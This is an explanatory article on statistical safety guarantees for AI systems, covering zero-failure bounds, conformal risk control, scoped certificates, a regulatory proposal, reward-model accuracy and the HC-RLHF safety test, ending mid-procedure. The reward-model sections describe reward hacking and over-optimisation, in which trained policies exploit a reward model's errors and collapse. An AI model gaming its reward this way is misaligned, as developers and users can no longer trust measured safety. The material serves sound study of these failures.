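# When a statistical safety guarantee for one component is used as a guarantee for the deployed AI system

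## What a statistical safety guarantee says and what it leaves out

A statistical safety guarantee is an upper bound on how often a system fails, with a stated level of confidence in that bound. Testers obtain it by running the system on a sample of cases and counting the failures. Medicine and engineering have relied on such bounds for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted them because nobody can tell how often a large neural network will fail by examining its inner workings.

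A statistical safety guarantee usually covers one part of a product. A public chatbot consists of a language model, input and output filters, software tools, written instructions and a population of users. A bound on one filter's error rate applies only to that filter, but a company, customer or regulator may misread it as a bound on the harm that the whole service does.

### The parts of a guarantee

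Suppose a company announces that, with 95% confidence, version 4 of its filter misses at most 2% of harmful messages. The 2% is the error level, the 95% is the confidence level, and the claim covers only version 4. The miss rate is the share of harmful messages that the filter fails to flag. It does not measure false alarms or how much damage a missed message does. The company has not said where the harmful test messages came from, so the population is unspecified and the 2% has no definite meaning.

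A failure rate per message doesn't determine how many users will see a bad answer. If a model gives one bad answer per 1,000 messages and the failures are independent, a conversation of 20 messages contains a bad answer about 2% of the time, and a user who sends 1,000 messages in a year has a 63% chance of getting at least one. If the failures instead cluster in the conversations of a few users, most people never see one, even though the rate per message is the same.

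Readers also tend to run the error level and the confidence level together. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, keep them apart in a method for deciding when a developer has tested enough. Their quantity R is the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure that no earlier test has shown. The developer picks a tolerance ε and an error probability α, and stops testing at a moment when

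P(R < ε) ≥ 1 − α.

With ε at 1% and α at 5%, at most one test campaign in twenty would stop while the chance of a new kind of failure was still 1% or more. An ordinary 95% bound is no longer valid if the developer checks it after every test and stops when it looks good. The bound of Li and colleagues holds at all stopping times at once, so the developer can check it after every test without invalidating it. But a fault that testers have already seen does not count towards R, no matter how often it recurs, because the method assumes that the developer has fixed it or planned for it. In the basic version, test inputs also come from the same fixed distribution as deployment inputs, though an extension allows for a known difference between the two.

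### No failures in n tests

The simplest guarantee comes from a test in which nothing went wrong. Let p be the true failure rate. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has just seen n passes can ask how large p could be before such a clean run would have been a surprise, and the usual convention puts surprise at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound after n tests without a failure is p ≈ 3/n.

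Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact upper bound on the rate of an event that has not occurred in n cases. It is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is one minus the confidence level. They apply it to small drug trials. Up to 31% of patients on a certain dose of the cancer drug cisplatin suffer irreversible hearing loss. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, a doctor can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 28%, which is only slightly lower than 31%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, present the 3/n rule, which they credit to Hanley, to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, and recommend it for n above 30.

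AI systems can be used so often that even a low failure rate allows many failures. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At a million uses a day, that result is compatible with 1,000 failures a day, but also with none. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

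This derivation depends heavily on the tests being independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 100 rewordings of each of 30 prompts, and the model either handles all rewordings of a prompt or fails on all of them. The developer then has 30 independent results, and the bound is about 10%.

### Conformal prediction and conformal risk control

The zero-failure bound measures a system as it stands. In conformal prediction, the developer instead chooses an error rate first, then uses held-out cases with known answers to find a threshold that achieves it. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes them for a model that sorts pictures into classes.

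1. Set aside n labelled cases that the model never saw in training. Give each a score that is high when the model does badly on it, for instance one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an error rate α and take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 500 cases and an error rate of 10%, this is the 451st score.
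4. Use that score as the threshold. For a new picture, output every answer whose score does not exceed it.

The output is a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at least 90% of the time. Statisticians call this rate "coverage," or in this case "conformal coverage."

The recipe depends on the cases being exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck, even though each card dealt changes what remains. Cases from before and after a change in the user population generally are not. If the new picture is exchangeable with the 500 held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking (leaving ties aside), so it falls at or below the 451st held-out score with probability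 451/501, just over 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) points out that the guarantee holds even when the model fits the data extremely poorly and the sample is small. However, a poor model's sets become so large that they are useless.

The 90% is also a marginal guarantee, meaning it is an average over all new cases and all the held-out samples the developer might have drawn. The figure for a particular group of users could be much lower.

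Many safety questions concern an error rate of a different kind, such as the share of harmful messages that get through or the share of a tumour that an image model overlooks. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to these. The system needs a dial that makes it more cautious, and each held-out case needs a loss, a number between 0 and 1, that never rises as the dial goes up. The developer then chooses the least cautious setting at which

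(sum of the losses on the n cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 represents the new case, whose loss is still unknown, so the formula sets it to the worst possible value. The guarantee then follows from exchangeability, which means the new case is as likely as any of the others to have a high loss. For a filter with 999 held-out harmful messages and a target miss rate of 1%, the rule permits at most nine misses.

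Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal risk control on images of polyps in the gut, with 1,000 held-out images and a target of 10% for the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the target, as the theorem guarantees, but many single splits must have exceeded 10%. A developer calibrates on one split and deploys the resulting threshold. Conformal risk control has an error level but no separate confidence level, so it does not guarantee that this particular threshold will meet the target.

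The original conformal risk control method requires that the loss never rise as the system becomes more cautious. Some losses break this condition, such as the share of wrong answers among those given by a system that declines questions when it is unsure. Raising the confidence threshold can remove a larger fraction of the right answers than of the wrong ones, which increases that share. For losses like this, the original method can miss its target by an arbitrary amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces the condition with one of stability. If the risk changes little when one case is added to or removed from the calibration data, the guarantee weakens by a correspondingly small amount. The main theorem still requires exchangeability.

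### Certified quantity, target quantity and transfer assumption

Statistical safety guarantees are theorems, and people usually disagree about what the numbers can be used for rather than about the mathematics. Three terms help locate the disagreement. The certified quantity is the number a guarantee bounds, such as a filter's miss rate on a test population. The target quantity is the number a decision depends on, such as the harm a deployed service causes. The transfer assumption is the further premise needed to infer a bound on the target quantity from a bound on the certified quantity.

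Engineers who work on cars, drones and other machines under software control have drawn much the same distinction. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, call a property of the model and data under analysis an abstract guarantee, and a property of the real machine in its surroundings an operational guarantee. An abstract guarantee becomes an operational one only if the assumptions linking the two hold. Their example is the assumption of "no distribution shift": what the machine observes in use follows the same distribution as the data on which its makers trained and calibrated the model. In the terms used here, with b for the certified bound and B for the bound wanted on the target:

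- certified quantity ≤ b, and the transfer assumption is true: target quantity ≤ B
- certified quantity ≤ b, and the transfer assumption is false: no bound on the target quantity

Suppose the model's 3,000 clean tests were all in English, but half of its users write in other languages, in which it fails 5% of the time. Its overall failure rate is then about 2.5%, or 25 times the bound of 0.1%. The theorem still holds for English. Another three million clean tests in English would shrink the bound about a thousandfold, but the model would still fail 5% of the time in other languages.

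If a transfer assumption is false, the guarantee gives no information about whether the system is safe. The system is not necessarily dangerous, since the model might be better in Portuguese than in English.

The survey found 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees in 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Authors were most explicit about their mathematical models. They often left assumptions about sensing and perception vague, and rarely stated those about neural components explicitly.

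### Writing the scope into the certificate

An obvious remedy is to make the assumptions part of the certificate. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, do this for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions and using tools. A "contract" in their sense is a list of conditions that an agent must respect, for example limits on which tools it may use and how much it may spend. They define a certificate as a triple. It consists of a lower confidence bound on the probability that every agent in the system fulfils its contract, the set of assumptions on which the bound rests, and a scope. The scope comprises the distribution of tasks, the versions of the models and the arrangement in which the agents pass work to one another. By definition the certificate makes no claim outside its scope, and a new mix of tasks, an upgraded model or a rearranged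 pipeline each puts the system outside it. (Most of the paper concerns how the failures of several agents combine, which is a problem of its own.)

Bhardwaj and colleagues also test their assumption that the sampled tasks are independent. They checked whether failures clustered in the order the tasks were run and found little clustering. In the worst case, it reduced the effective sample size by about 13%. When they recomputed the bounds assuming much stronger clustering than they had measured, the certified reliability fell by at most 2.69 percentage points. This is solid evidence for the bound within its scope, but it does not show whether next month's tasks will resemble the tested ones. The whole test ran in roughly four hours on a single day, using artificial tasks from retail and finance. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how quickly a certificate decays as deployment conditions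 drift from those of the test. They also wrote both the contracts and the code that scores them, which they concede could have inflated the measured compliance.

Taken literally, the definition means that a certificate lasts only until the model is replaced, so a provider that replaces its model every two months must test again every two months. Bhardwaj and colleagues intend this. They call it an anti-pattern for software to silently carry a certificate over to an upgraded model, and they expect a team that treats the bound as a property of its system will be wrong the first time it upgrades.

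### "Bounding the Black Box": a certificate for regulators

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to demonstrate safety before selling them. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that neither the Act nor its American and Chinese counterparts put a number on acceptable risk. They propose that public authorities assess systems in two stages. In the first, the authority sets an acceptable failure probability and an operating domain, meaning the range of disturbances (sensor noise, glare, changes of wording) under which the system must keep working. Levy and Perl regard the choice of probability as a value judgement, like setting a speed limit, that engineers cannot make on the public's behalf. In the second stage, statistical tools called RoMA and gRoMA compute an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if the bound does not exceed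 the acceptable probability.

RoMA adds random disturbances of the declared kind to one input and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each disturbed copy. If these values follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often that confidence would exceed a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of one category, such as images that contain a pedestrian, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. Neither tool needs access to the network's internals.

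Levy and Perl state that the certificate does not cover inputs outside the declared domain, deliberate attacks, fairness or explainability, and that it lapses when the maker materially updates the system or its surroundings change. There is no formal guarantee if the values do not follow a bell curve, and they often do not when the tool tests language models on random typing errors. One of their remedies is to redefine the domain until the curve fits, for instance by replacing typing errors with substitutions of similar meaning. This restores the formal guarantee, but the certificate then covers disturbances chosen partly because the method can handle them. Levy and Perl do require the maker to flag any uncertified regions.

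The proposal's worked example is the vision system of an automatic emergency brake, with an acceptable failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, a figure borrowed from aviation. If such a system passed, a regulator could infer that, for this version of the network, random disturbances of the declared kinds turn a correct detection into a wrong one no more often than the certified rate. This inference carries the stated chance of error and depends on how well the bell curve fits. An independent laboratory could repeat the test and refute the claim if it were false. The best argument for the proposal is that it lets a regulator do more than a file of process documents would.

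The regulator could not infer that the car will hit a pedestrian less than once in a billion hours. gRoMA scores only images that the network classifies correctly before they are disturbed, so it leaves out a pedestrian whom the network misses in clear daylight. The tools also measure a probability per disturbed image, while the target is a rate per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per image would allow up to about one failure in 10,000 hours. Levy and Perl partly account for this difference with weights for how often the car will meet glare, a scratched lens or sensor noise, but those weights are estimates that the test does not certify.

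It may also be impossible to establish a probability of 10⁻⁹ this way. Levy and Perl note that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance using Hoeffding's inequality, which supplies gRoMA's margin. A margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ images. The zero-failure bound would still require about five billion tests without a failure at the same confidence. The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from much coarser comparisons, in which its estimates came within 1% of an exact count on networks of 300 neurons. That level of agreement does not support a claim about one-in-a-billion events. Levy and Perl present the brake as a proof of concept and leave certification of a real deployed system to future work.

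One suggestion for conditions outside the declared domain, such as extreme weather, is a monitor that detects the change while the car is moving and brings the car to a safe state. The monitor would also miss some changes, at a rate that the vision network's certificate does not bound.

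## Reward-model accuracy and the behaviour of the model trained on it

A certificate like Levy and Perl's stops applying when a system's surroundings change. A language model can leave its tested range even without such a change, because training alters what it writes. Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second network that scores responses roughly as a person would. They test the reward model on a fixed collection of responses, then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, including some that do so only because the reward model misjudges them.

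The guarantee covers the reward model's accuracy on the test collection, but it is used to judge how good or how safe the trained chatbot's responses are. Sampling error is rarely the problem, since with 2,000 test pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is under two percentage points. Extending the guarantee to the chatbot also requires the reward model to be about as reliable on the responses it favours as it was on those in the test, and this assumption is harder to defend.

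### How developers train and test a reward model

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one, which comes from a person or from another model. The usual recipe, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, also follow, assumes that scores and choices are related by the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

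where r is the score. If A leads by one point, people should choose it 73% of the time, and with a lead of three points, 95% of the time. Training adjusts the network until the choices in the data are as probable as possible under this formula. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes nothing.

Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. Accuracy does not reflect how far apart the two scores are, and it depends on which pairs are in the test. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that during training the reward model scores only responses from the current version of the language model. If those responses differ much from the ones in a public benchmark, accuracy on the benchmark can be misleading.

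### Two uses of the score

In best-of-N selection, the developer leaves the language model unchanged. For each prompt, the model writes N responses independently, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Researchers call the model in training the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses. The training algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the probability of high-scoring responses. Developers know that the scores are imperfect, so they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model and maximise

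mean score − β · KL.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio over the new policy's responses, measured in nats. A response's density ratio is how many times more likely it is under the new policy than under the starting model. The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

Best-of-N also has a KL divergence, because selection makes some responses more likely than they were before. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives the known upper limit, ln N − (N − 1)/N. Researchers use this limit to compare the two methods on one scale.

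### A reward model that is 98% accurate

Suppose that 1% of a model's responses are bad, for example because they confidently give dangerous medical advice. Suppose also that the reward model scores every bad response above every good one but ranks all other pairs correctly. If a tester draws two responses at random, the probability of getting one bad and one good response is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98%. The reward model misranks only these pairs, so its accuracy is about 98%, far above what the best reward models achieve on current benchmarks.

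A single unselected response is bad 1% of the time. Best-of-N returns a bad response whenever at least one of the N candidates is bad, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N. This is about 15% with 16 candidates, 63% with 100, and 99% with 500, so the user would have been safer without selection.

The example is deliberately extreme. If the reward model's mistakes fell on responses with middling scores, those responses would rarely be selected, and a model with 98% accuracy would work well for the user. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish that reward model from the one in the example.

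### The density ratio between test and use

Whether a tested error rate carries over depends on how much likelier the policy makes the responses on which the reward model errs. Write μ(y) for the probability of response y in the test data, π(y) for its probability under the policy, and e(y) for the size of the reward model's error on it. Suppose the density ratio π(y)/μ(y) is at most C for every response. Then

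mean error under the policy = Σ π(y) e(y) = Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · e(y) ≤ C · Σ μ(y) e(y).

The last sum is the mean error in the test, so the policy's mean error is at most C times that. The same argument works for rates. If the reward model badly overrates 1% of test responses, it badly overrates at most C × 1% of the policy's responses.

For best-of-N, C is at most N, provided the test responses come from the same model and the same kinds of prompt. Selection can return a response y only if at least one of the N candidates is y, and the chance of that is at most N · μ(y). In the worked example this simple limit is close to the truth for small N:

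| N | Bad responses returned | Limit from the density ratio | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 16 | 15% | 16% | 1.8 nats |
| 100 | 63% | 100% | 3.6 nats |
| 500 | 99% | none | 5.2 nats |

A developer could build a real guarantee on this. Keeping overrated bad responses below 1% with 16 candidates requires a tested rate below 0.0625%. By the 3/n rule, showing that takes 4,800 independent test responses with no such case. With 500 candidates, it takes 150,000. The tester must check individual responses for errors, because there is no general way to convert between pairwise accuracy and mean error. A reward model can rank every pair correctly while its scores are far from the truth.

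The largest ratio is a pessimistic measure, because it may belong to a response that the reward model scores correctly. Theorists often use the average of the density ratio over the policy's responses instead. If this average is C̄ and the mean squared error in the test is ε², the policy's mean error is at most √(C̄ · ε²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that any method of choosing responses with an imperfect reward model will, in some cases, fall short of a policy with average ratio C̄ by at least a quarter of √(C̄ · ε²). Extra computation cannot remove this shortfall, because the reward model does not contain the missing information.

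### Why a KL penalty limits the ratio only weakly

A KL penalty limits the average logarithm of the density ratio, not the ratio itself. A response that has become a million times more likely adds only about 14 nats times its new probability. A KL figure therefore guarantees little. By Pinsker's inequality, which Aminian and colleagues use to bound how much reward a policy can gain, the probability of any event can differ by at most √(K/2) between the starting model and a policy K nats from it. For best-of-16, with 1.8 nats, that allows a change of 96 percentage points. For the bound to hold the change to five points, K would have to be 0.005, and even best-of-2 can reach 0.19.

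The policy that maximises the penalised score multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If scores run from 0 to R, the density ratio can therefore reach about e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is roughly 22,000.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) replace the logarithm with the ratio itself. Their penalty is based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the average density ratio, and that average also governs how well the reward model's accuracy transfers. The ratio is then at most 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. With the same R and β, 1 + R/β is 11.

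If the bad 1% of responses in the example score 1 and all others score about 0.5, the KL-penalised optimum with β at 0.1 gives a bad response 60% of the time, although it is only about 2 nats from the starting model. A chi-squared penalty with the same β gives one about 6% of the time. A developer could also get the KL version down to 6% by raising β to about 0.3, so comparing the two at equal β overstates the advantage of the chi-squared penalty. But raising β also limits how far the policy can shift towards responses that really are better. Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct a case in which every choice of β for a standard KL-based method either over-optimises or is far too cautious, while their method has a setting that avoids both.

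The theorem guarantees that the trained policy is nearly as good as any policy whose responses are well represented in the preference data. It assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the ideal policy. The bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores, so with realistic amounts of data it would be too loose to use for certification. The theorem compares policies by mean reward. If every well-represented policy occasionally gives dangerous advice, the trained policy may do so too.

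Best-of-N can use the same idea without any training. Huang, Block and colleagues apply a chi-squared penalty by rejecting some candidates at random, and they prove that their method does not get worse as N grows. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N rose with N and then fell, while the accuracy of their method levelled off. Aminian and colleagues analyse a milder remedy, which draws the final response at random from the N candidates, favouring those with higher scores. It helps most when the reward model is poor.

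### Over-optimisation since 2022

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how optimising a learned score eventually makes responses worse. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained other reward models, called proxies, on its labels. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined, even as the proxy's own score kept improving. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites later work showing that this rise and decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished responses.

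Gao and his colleagues could not find a clean law for how the amount of preference data changes the picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL budget of K, the attainable gain in true reward grows as

√(min(log M, K)).

The formula reflects two limits. A policy that stays close to the starting model cannot put most of its probability on the best responses, even with perfect information about which ones they are. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they cannot identify anything better than the best of those. A developer should therefore increase the budget K in step with log M, because a smaller budget leaves some of the data unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

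Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M, the number of comparisons, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57%. Log M without the root explained 99.0%, so the data for that proxy don't settle which of the two logarithmic forms is correct. Both forms imply diminishing returns from more comparisons. Under the square-root law, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

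This law concerns mean reward as measured by another learned model. The experiments reweighted or selected responses from fixed pools and did not train a policy. Aouad and colleagues name human preferences and policy training as the next things to test. The theory also assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve, so it assigns little probability to a rare, disastrous response that receives a high score.

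### How well benchmark accuracy predicts results

RewardBench 2 is the fullest test of whether reward-model accuracy is useful in practice. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains: factuality, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Earlier benchmarks often reused prompts from the tests that developers later apply to the finished model, which makes benchmark scores appear to agree with those test results more closely than they do. For most prompts the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The best existing reward model that Malik and colleagues tested scored 84.1%, and leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

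Malik and colleagues then used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection. One language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 candidate answers to each prompt in seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result on the seven tests was 0.87, so the benchmark is useful for choosing a reward model for this purpose.

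This is expected in theory, because best-of-16 can raise the probability of any response at most 16-fold, so the reward model mostly scores responses like those in an ordinary test. The benchmark is also a small version of the same task, picking the best of four responses. Still, a correlation describes how reward models compare with one another and does not bound the error of any one of them. None of the seven tests was devoted to dangerous responses either, so a developer cannot infer from the 0.87 correlation how often selection lets one through.

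In reinforcement learning the relationship was much weaker. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and averaged the results over nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1. Reward models with low benchmark accuracy gave poor results, but those with accuracy between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced policies of about the same quality. These policies scored close to the 60.3 of a comparable model that its makers had trained directly on preference pairs.

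Some reward models near the top of the benchmark did worse than this. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had different lineages, for instance when Malik and colleagues built the reward model from Llama 3.1 Instruct and the policy from Tulu 3. This happened even though those two models descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The effect of lineage persisted with a weaker KL penalty, and scores on other benchmarks failed to predict PPO results in the same way. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good reinforcement learning but not sufficient, and they advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's lineage. Their figures may understate the problem, because they report the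 best intermediate version of the policy for each reward model, so a policy that improved and later collapsed would count as a success.

Reward-model accuracy predicts downstream behaviour better when the accuracy test resembles the intended use. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models judge whether answers suit individual users. Each test pair contains two responses of good general quality, only one of which meets the user's stated needs. Human raters scored the better responses about 4.9 out of 5 on those needs and the worse ones about 1.5. The most accurate reward model reached only 75.94% accuracy in its best domain. Scores on this benchmark predicted personalised results better than earlier benchmarks did, for both best-of-N and PPO. Some of that agreement comes from the study's design, because Ma and colleagues used the same kind of personal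 criteria to write the test pairs and to grade the final responses. A developer with a well-defined target can also use the same criteria for both, which is a sensible way to narrow the gap between a reward model's accuracy and the behaviour of the model trained on it.

### An accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

One reason for the weak link in reinforcement learning is that a reward model can rank responses correctly while giving them nearly identical scores. Suppose it scores a good, a middling and a bad response at 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499. The ranking is perfect, but the differences are so small that they provide very little training signal. Razin and colleagues measure this spread by reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses that the current policy is likely to give. Rescaling all the scores may not help. If the reward model separates only responses that the policy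 almost never writes, the scores of the likely ones remain bunched together on any scale.

The time needed for a given improvement provably grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the lower bound on that time is ten times longer. This holds for improvement in the expected true reward as well as in the score. A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly but is arbitrarily slow to raise the true reward, and another that ranks almost no pairs correctly but raises it quickly. An inaccurate model can be fast if it scores a few excellent responses far above all others, even if it orders the rest wrongly.

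This second theorem applies to simplified policies with a separate adjustable number for each response, but Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. In some cases, training on a proxy reward with higher variance gave better results than training on the true reward. Variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for training one language model can fail with another, which is consistent with the lineage effect in RewardBench 2.

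Slow training is a different failure from the one in the worked example. The policy stays close to where it started, so the reward model does little damage. But if a company relies on training to remove dangerous behaviour, much of that behaviour would remain, regardless of the reward model's measured accuracy.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) sort reward-model errors in policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, by their effect on the true reward. Underrating a mediocre response that the policy gives often can help, because training does not get stuck on that response and moves on to better ones sooner. An error on a response that the starting policy almost never gives has almost no effect, because each response influences training in proportion to its current probability. Such an error can still affect best-of-N, which will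 find even a very rare overrated response if given enough candidates.

The protection is weaker than it sounds because the theorem requires the starting probability of the mis-scored responses to be exponentially small in the length of training. With the theorem's other constants set to convenient values, keeping the final policy within five percentage points of the error-free one requires a starting probability of about two in a million for one unit of training time, and one in ten billion for two units. The bad 1% in the worked example is far above both limits. Shang and colleagues also designed versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

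### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

Many recent reward models are generative, meaning they are language models that compare two responses in writing and end with a verdict, so a tester can examine the reasoning as well as the answer. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately with two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by no more than 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

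The written reasons differed more than the verdicts. In one illustration, a user describes a humiliating presentation, and the better reply is the sympathetic one. A reward model can choose that reply because it has bullet points. The verdict is correct, but a policy trained on such verdicts learns to write bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the reward model's reasons matched it. On the benchmark HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that did not match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

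They then defined a fidelity score, the share of pairs with both a correct verdict and matching reasons. Across the reward models they had used for training, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.37 with the quality of the resulting policy, and the fidelity score had a correlation of 0.95. On the other two benchmarks, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.22 for accuracy, and 0.92 and 0.96 for fidelity.

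The contrast is striking, but it rests on only a handful of reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, probably accounts for much of it. Lai and colleagues list the results for the other six. Among those, accuracy on HelpSteer3 has a correlation of about 0.81 with the policy's average result, and fidelity has one of about 0.90. Accuracy was therefore a reasonably good predictor except for RRM-32B, which ruined the policy trained on it. That record is tolerable for choosing a good reward model but poor for a safety guarantee, which is supposed to rule out such a collapse.

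Requiring sound reasons when training the reward model seems to help. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that had mismatched reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training on both verdicts and reasons cut that share to 29.2%. The policy trained with this second reward model averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the verdict-only reward model and 53.9 before training.

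Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy, even within one family of models. They trained policies to write stories, using reward models that reason before giving a verdict and others that give only the verdict. The reasoning versions were more accurate at every size, but the verdict-only versions produced policies with a higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. After the peak, policies trained with the verdict-only versions lost an average of 60 points on a chess-style Elo rating, compared with 130 for the others. Within a single training run, one reasoning reward model was better for training policies when its accuracy was 79.2% than it was later, at 82.3%.

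The length of policy training also mattered. Training had raised one reasoning reward model's accuracy from about 60% to 83%, and the policy trained on it reached a much higher peak than the policy trained on the untrained version. By the end of the run, however, its rating had fallen to 501, below the other policy's 542. A developer who had chosen the reward model by accuracy and stopped policy training at a fixed date would have shipped the worse policy.

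Raychev and colleagues rated the stories with a gold model instead of human raters. The model agrees with the votes of Reddit readers 79% of the time on human-written stories, but its agreement with readers on the stories of a heavily trained policy is unknown. High ratings did not guarantee variety. In one of the verdict-only runs, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of run, it preferred the verdict-only version in 42, close to the 40 expected by chance. The measurement of the target thus itself depends on a learned score, as it does in safety tests that use a cost model to recognise harm.

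## A high-confidence safety test scored by a learned model of harm

A cost model is a network that scores how harmful a response is. Developers train it like a reward model, except that people mark the more harmful response in each pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses one in HC-RLHF, a training method with a statistical safety guarantee. The guarantee applies to the average cost of the trained language model's responses, which is a proxy for the harm those responses do.

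HC-RLHF builds on Safe RLHF, an earlier method that makes a language model as helpful as possible, according to a reward model, while trying to keep its average harm score at or below zero. Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the finished model will meet this limit on new prompts. HC-RLHF adds a test on held-out prompts and returns no model if the candidate fails.

### How the test works

The procedure has four steps.

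1. Split the available prompts into a training set and a test set. Chittepu and colleagues reserved 4,000 prompts for the test in their main experiments.
2. Train a candidate on the training set to earn as much reward as possible, subject to the limit: mean cost + K · (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ 0. The second term makes this limit stricter than the one in the test, so a candidate that meets it will probably pass.
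3. Have the candidate answer the m test prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and compute the upper bound U = mean cost + t · s/√m. Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For 90% confidence and thousands of prompts, t is about 1.28.
4. If U is at or below zero, return the candidate. Otherwise return "no solution found".

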